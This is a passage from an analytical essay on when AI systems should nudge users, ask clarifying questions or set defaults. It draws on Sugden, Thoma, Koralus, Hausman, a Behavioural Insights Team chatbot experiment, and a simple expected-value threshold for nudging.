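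Explaining options fits this standard well. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, imagines a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over mince pies because they don't know the pies are sweet and meat-free. An assistant that explained this would give them an option they didn't know they had. According to Collins, Sugden also favours clear prices for goods that people use together, such as printers and cartridges, and cooling-off periods after offers that rush people into deciding. He accepts calorie counts on menus, but doesn't think they have failed if people keep buying the high-calorie food. By the same reasoning, an assistant could tell a user that a film ends at one in the morning, and the information wouldn't have failed if the user watched the film anyway.

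Thoma objects that Sugden's standard ranks two sets of options only if one contains the other. This leaves out most of what an assistant does. An assistant could make 120 shortlists of three from ten films, and no shortlist contains another, so the standard can't rank any of them above the rest or guide the assistant in picking one. The standard would rank a list of all ten above every shortlist, but the user may have asked for three to avoid reading ten. Whichever three the assistant picks, it makes the user more likely to choose those films.

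Sugden thinks people exaggerate the burden of long lists. He points out that later research failed to replicate a famous experiment in which shoppers bought less jam when they could sample 24 kinds instead of six, and that Amazon does well by offering enormous choice. But according to Collins, he accepts that long menus of pension plans lead people to choose badly. Thoma suggests a middle way, based on Bernheim and Rangel's rule of ranking one option above another only if the person's choices never contradict that ranking. If a customer never takes liquorice when other sweets are available, an assistant can leave it off the list. This still requires some knowledge of the customer, but no theory about what they would want if they were perfectly rational.

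Another objection to the standard, from the economist Christian Schubert, is that people often want to restrict their own later choices, as the bedtime user does when they agree to a lock at four in the afternoon. In Sugden's formal analysis, the chance to do this has no value. Sugden concedes that some people reasonably want such restrictions, for instance against addictive products, but considers them exceptions. He also notes that a competitive market would sell people both the lock and a way to escape it. An assistant that did whatever its user wanted at each moment would likewise set the lock at four and remove it at eleven.

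His reply to Schubert is fair for people like the flat-hunter, who has inconsistent preferences but doesn't want to restrict their own future choices. It applies less well to the people who most want an assistant's help with self-control. The paper *Taking psychology seriously* similarly calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction, but insufficient because it takes too little account of psychology.

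### Questions instead of answers

Some people have enough options but haven't thought about them. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) proposes that AI should help them as a good philosophy tutor helps a student. The tutor makes sure the student faces the main questions about a subject, but lets the student answer them. The two may end up disagreeing without either having failed.

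Koralus calls the aim "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it after considering any of an appropriate range of questions. In one of Koralus's examples, a hurried customer orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would order the same thing if they stopped to think about health and delivery time. Then the delivery app adds a large banner showing what is most popular today, without removing any options. The customer worries about missing out and orders the popular item instead, though they wouldn't stand by that choice if they thought about it.

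To apply this test, an assistant has to know which questions are appropriate, but not which meal is better for the customer. Koralus accepts that which questions are appropriate can never be settled completely. Someone choosing a flat may settle on one if they consider only the questions a property investor would ask, and on another if they consider a keen cyclist's questions. Koralus would let users choose the communities whose questions they want to adopt. The assistant still has to learn which questions matter to the user, but users can probably tell it that more easily than they can rank the flats.

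Asking questions can also steer a user, as the restaurant model showed. Koralus admits that asking a question or highlighting a fact doesn't guarantee that a person's new view is their own, and requires the assistant to aim at the user's equilibrium. But a user who sees only the questions can't easily check what the assistant is aiming at. They would be more likely to notice slanted questions if they could compare them with someone else's.

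The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which began as the British government's "nudge unit", has tested a simple version of this kind of help. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States worked through problems designed to bring out common biases. BIT randomly assigned them to four groups. The first had no AI. The second could choose to consult Pip, a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the third had to consult it before answering. The fourth had to consult a version of Pip that BIT had told to ask questions, such as what a successful outcome would look like, instead of giving answers.

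The numbers below measure how much people's answers changed with something that arguably shouldn't matter, such as how much money they had already spent. Bold marks a difference from the group without AI that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Problem | No AI | Had to consult Pip | Pip asked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a worse meeting room because more money has gone on it | 29 points | **16 points** | 24 points |
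| Switching to a slower-to-arrive taxi route after one unlucky trip | 32 points | **10 points** | 25 points |
| Guessing daily births in the US after seeing a random number | 24,000 births | **2,000 births** | 20,000 births |
| Giving up a cheap subscription when a pointless third offer appears | 10 points | **30 points** | 17 points |
| Approving of diverting a train to save five people, but not of pushing a man in front of it | 71 points | 67 points | **56 points** |

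Direct advice worked well on the first three problems, which have a better answer whatever the person's tastes. The library's free room has better facilities than the hotel's, one route makes fewer drivers late, and about 9,900 babies are born each day. Questions had little effect on these problems, and someone who doesn't know the birth rate needs a figure more than a prompt to examine their assumptions.

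The subscription problem is different because the right choice depends on whether the person wants a printed magazine. Pip did worst on this problem, the only consumer choice where good advice depended on what the person wanted, and its direct advice made people less consistent. When BIT tried Pip out, Pip sometimes treated the expensive subscription as a trick if there were only two offers, but called the same subscription the most logical choice if there was a third.

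Questions clearly changed answers only on the moral problem. People's judgements about the two cases became more alike, mostly because more of them approved of pushing the man (about 27 percent, compared with 14 percent). Whether this is an improvement is debatable because, as BIT notes, a follower of Kant can consistently accept the diversion and reject the push, since pushing the man uses him as a means.

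These results are less certain than the sample size suggests. Of the people who started without AI, 94 percent finished, compared with only 65 percent of those who used the version that asked questions, and the people who quit differed from those who stayed. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, these dropouts could make some of the effects much smaller or reverse them. When everyone faced two new problems without Pip, the groups that had used it were no less biased than the others. The experiment also tested only questions, whereas a good tutor would have supplied the missing facts too, so it is weak evidence against Koralus's proposal.

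### What people say when they see how they use AI

Whether people want questions or answers may depend on when they are asked. Cheng and colleagues, who studied people using AI systems as authorities on personal matters, distinguish requests for a verdict from requests for help in reaching one. For example, a user can request a verdict by asking "Does this text mean that she is upset?" or keep the judgement for themselves by asking "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" The researchers make the same distinction for moral judgements, decisions and for personal messages, which an assistant can either write or edit.

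Before seeing the analysis of their messages, only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role they used AI in most often. People tended to overestimate how much they asked for help with thinking and underestimate how much they asked for verdicts. In their written reactions, 35 expressed surprise, and one asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. Nineteen said they intended to ask for fewer verdicts. Among each person's questions on personal matters, the odds that a message asked for a verdict had been rising by around 40 percent a year.

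This is only partial evidence that people would rather have help with thinking. When the researchers asked these 52 people how an AI system should respond to personal questions, the largest group, 24 people, wanted an equal balance of direction and support. Another 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and six towards being told what to do. One participant said they let AI make decisions when they are under stress and go back to working things out for themselves when life calms down. Answering this person with questions during a crisis would be unhelpful, and perhaps unkind.

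In a separate test, 198 people compared ordinary answers with answers from models retrained to give fewer verdicts. They chose the retrained models' answers 46 percent of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53 percent of the time when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. The second figure is too close to half to show a clear preference. A developer who trained on responses to the first question would get an assistant that gives more verdicts, and some of its users would be unhappy about that if they saw a summary of their own messages.

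An assistant that prompts reflection without being asked also assumes that what people prefer when they look back over their messages is closer to their true preference than what they prefer when they want an answer. The user can remove much of this guesswork with a sentence about what they want. Cheng and colleagues found that models gave fewer verdicts when the prompt stated that the user wanted to work the matter out alone. When models from three leading companies had to guess the user's goal instead, they guessed "fast answer" about half the time.

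### Reminders, defaults and rules of thumb

When a user sets up a reminder, they have already decided what the help is for, so the assistant only needs to keep track of the time and notice if the request has lapsed. However, an earlier request may no longer reflect what the user wants. They may have changed jobs and stopped needing to be up at seven, or they may have asked for reminders during one bad week and then put up with them for a year. The assistant can ask now and then whether to continue, preferably in the afternoon as well as at eleven at night.

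A default needs a different justification, because the user may never have mentioned the subject. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, now accepts that Thaler and Sunstein assume an inner rational agent, but argues that nudgers can do without the assumption. They can rely instead on rules of thumb about what is good for most people. To put fruit at the front of a cafeteria, for example, the manager needs only three claims:

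- Fruit is a healthier dessert than chocolate mousse.
- It is good to be healthier.
- Eating mousse instead of fruit has no other benefit that is generally important.

None of these rules of thumb is about any particular customer's true preferences. Hausman admits that they leave the nature of well-being unexplained and that nobody has rigorously tested many of them. They would be a poor basis for banning mousse, but Hausman thinks they are good enough to justify moving the fruit, because someone who wants the mousse can easily take it.

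For a bedtime default, the first two claims seem fine, since sleep is healthier than late-night videos and health is good. The third is doubtful, because the two hours before one in the morning may be the only free time a parent of small children gets all day. In another of Hausman's examples, the words "Look right" painted on London streets help pedestrians avoid being hit by a bus, and it is hard to think of any important benefit they lose by avoiding it. Rules of thumb work best where the other option has few benefits.

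Hausman's argument also requires the nudger to have the authority to promote people's well-being. A government arguably has this authority, and a cafeteria owner perhaps has it over how the desserts are arranged, but a company doesn't get it just by selling someone an assistant. The user could grant it, for instance by choosing a setting that allows health-related defaults. The argument applies only to weak nudges, so it covers a notice that automatic play has stopped, but not a skilled attempt to persuade the user to go to bed.

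A rule of thumb makes little use of personal data, but the assistant can still use that data to find exceptions. If the user works night shifts, or has said that late evenings are their only time alone, the assistant has a good reason to drop the rule. Finding one such reason takes much less knowledge than showing that the rule is right for this user.

Giving everyone the same published default also gives them a shared experience to discuss or complain about. Koralus criticises personalised nudges for removing this, as when one person sees a warning about sugar and their neighbour doesn't. If every nudge were different, people would share only a general notice that their AI may be nudging them, which Koralus expects to be as useless as the cookie banners on websites.

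### When a nudge pays

Unrequested steering requires the most knowledge, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Let p be the chance that a nudge is right for the user, G what they gain if it is, L what they lose if it isn't, and c the cost of the nudge itself, such as irritation. On average, the nudge leaves the user better off if

pG > (1 − p)L + c

which is the same as

p > (L + c) / (G + L).

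With Ben's gain and Ada's loss, G = 3.5 and L = 1, and with c = 0, the threshold for p is about 22 percent, as before. If G and L are swapped, it rises to about 78 percent. An assistant that puts p at 50 percent should therefore nudge in the first case but not in the second. If the nudge irritates the user enough that c = 0.5, the two thresholds rise to 33 and 89 percent.

The assistant could also ask first. Suppose a question takes time and attention worth 0.2 to the user, who answers it correctly. The assistant then nudges only when it is right to, so asking is worth pG − 0.2 on average. The table uses G = 3.5, L = 1 and c = 0 again.

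| Chance that the nudge is right | Do nothing | Nudge | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −0.78 | −0.03 | Do nothing |
| 50% | 0 | 1.25 | 1.55 | Ask |
| 90% | 0 | 3.05 | 2.95 | Nudge |

In this case, asking is best when p is between about 6 and 80 percent. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 3.5, asking is best when p is between 20 and 94 percent. An uncertain assistant can therefore usually ask a quick question instead of risking a nudge.

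Researchers who build assistants use much the same reasoning to decide when a program should ask what its user meant. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) connects this reasoning to earlier principles by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, and *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that uncertainty matters most when mistakes are costly. An earlier version of OpenAI's rules, reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), gives the example of a message meant for someone's spouse going to their ex. Questions also take attention that the user may need elsewhere. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), several tasks compete for one person's help, so it may be better for an assistant to look for a missing fact itself.

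Being able to undo a mistake lowers the threshold for nudging because it makes the loss smaller. If G = 1 and L = 3.5, but the user can reverse a wrong nudge and so reduce the loss to 0.25, the threshold falls from 78 to 20 percent. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes such corrections into account. Before each step, it estimates how much an answer from the user would improve what it does next, subtracts a penalty for asking, and compares the result with acting at once. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, the system asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods tested.

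In a simulated kitchen, the system satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, such as one for non-dairy milk. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Thinking longer didn't make up the difference for ordinary reasoning models, which asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues haven't yet tested the system with real users, who may give vaguer answers or tire of being asked.

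Letting users correct an assistant helps only if they notice its mistakes. Someone who wanted oat milk will notice cow's milk in their coffee. But if an assistant wrongly nudges someone to go to bed instead of watching a film, they may never find out how good the film was, and they can't get the evening back.

Making a nudge easy to refuse reduces the knowledge it needs only if the people it would harm refuse more often than the people it would help. Suppose again that G = 1 and L = 3.5. If 90 percent of the people the nudge would harm refuse it, and nobody else does, the average loss falls to 0.35 and the threshold to 26 percent. But if the people it would help refuse just as often, the average gain shrinks by the same proportion, and the threshold stays at 78 percent. Ada and Ben, who watch on the same evenings for different reasons, might well refuse at the same rate. If so, their refusals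 would still protect their freedom but wouldn't lower the threshold.

All these calculations depend on there being a fact about what the user prefers, with p as the chance of guessing it correctly. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' model, each user likewise has a hidden intent before the conversation begins. This assumption is reasonable for milk, but the flat-hunter may have no such intent, in which case p, G and L have no correct values.

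Entering zero for both the gain and the loss wouldn't solve this, because it would treat the flat-hunter as indifferent. A tiny advantage to one side, such as a small commission for the company, would then be enough to decide which flat the assistant recommends. The assistant also can't safely estimate p by asking people afterwards whether the nudge was right. A nudge that changes what people want could seem right every time, which would give the assistant even more reason to use it.
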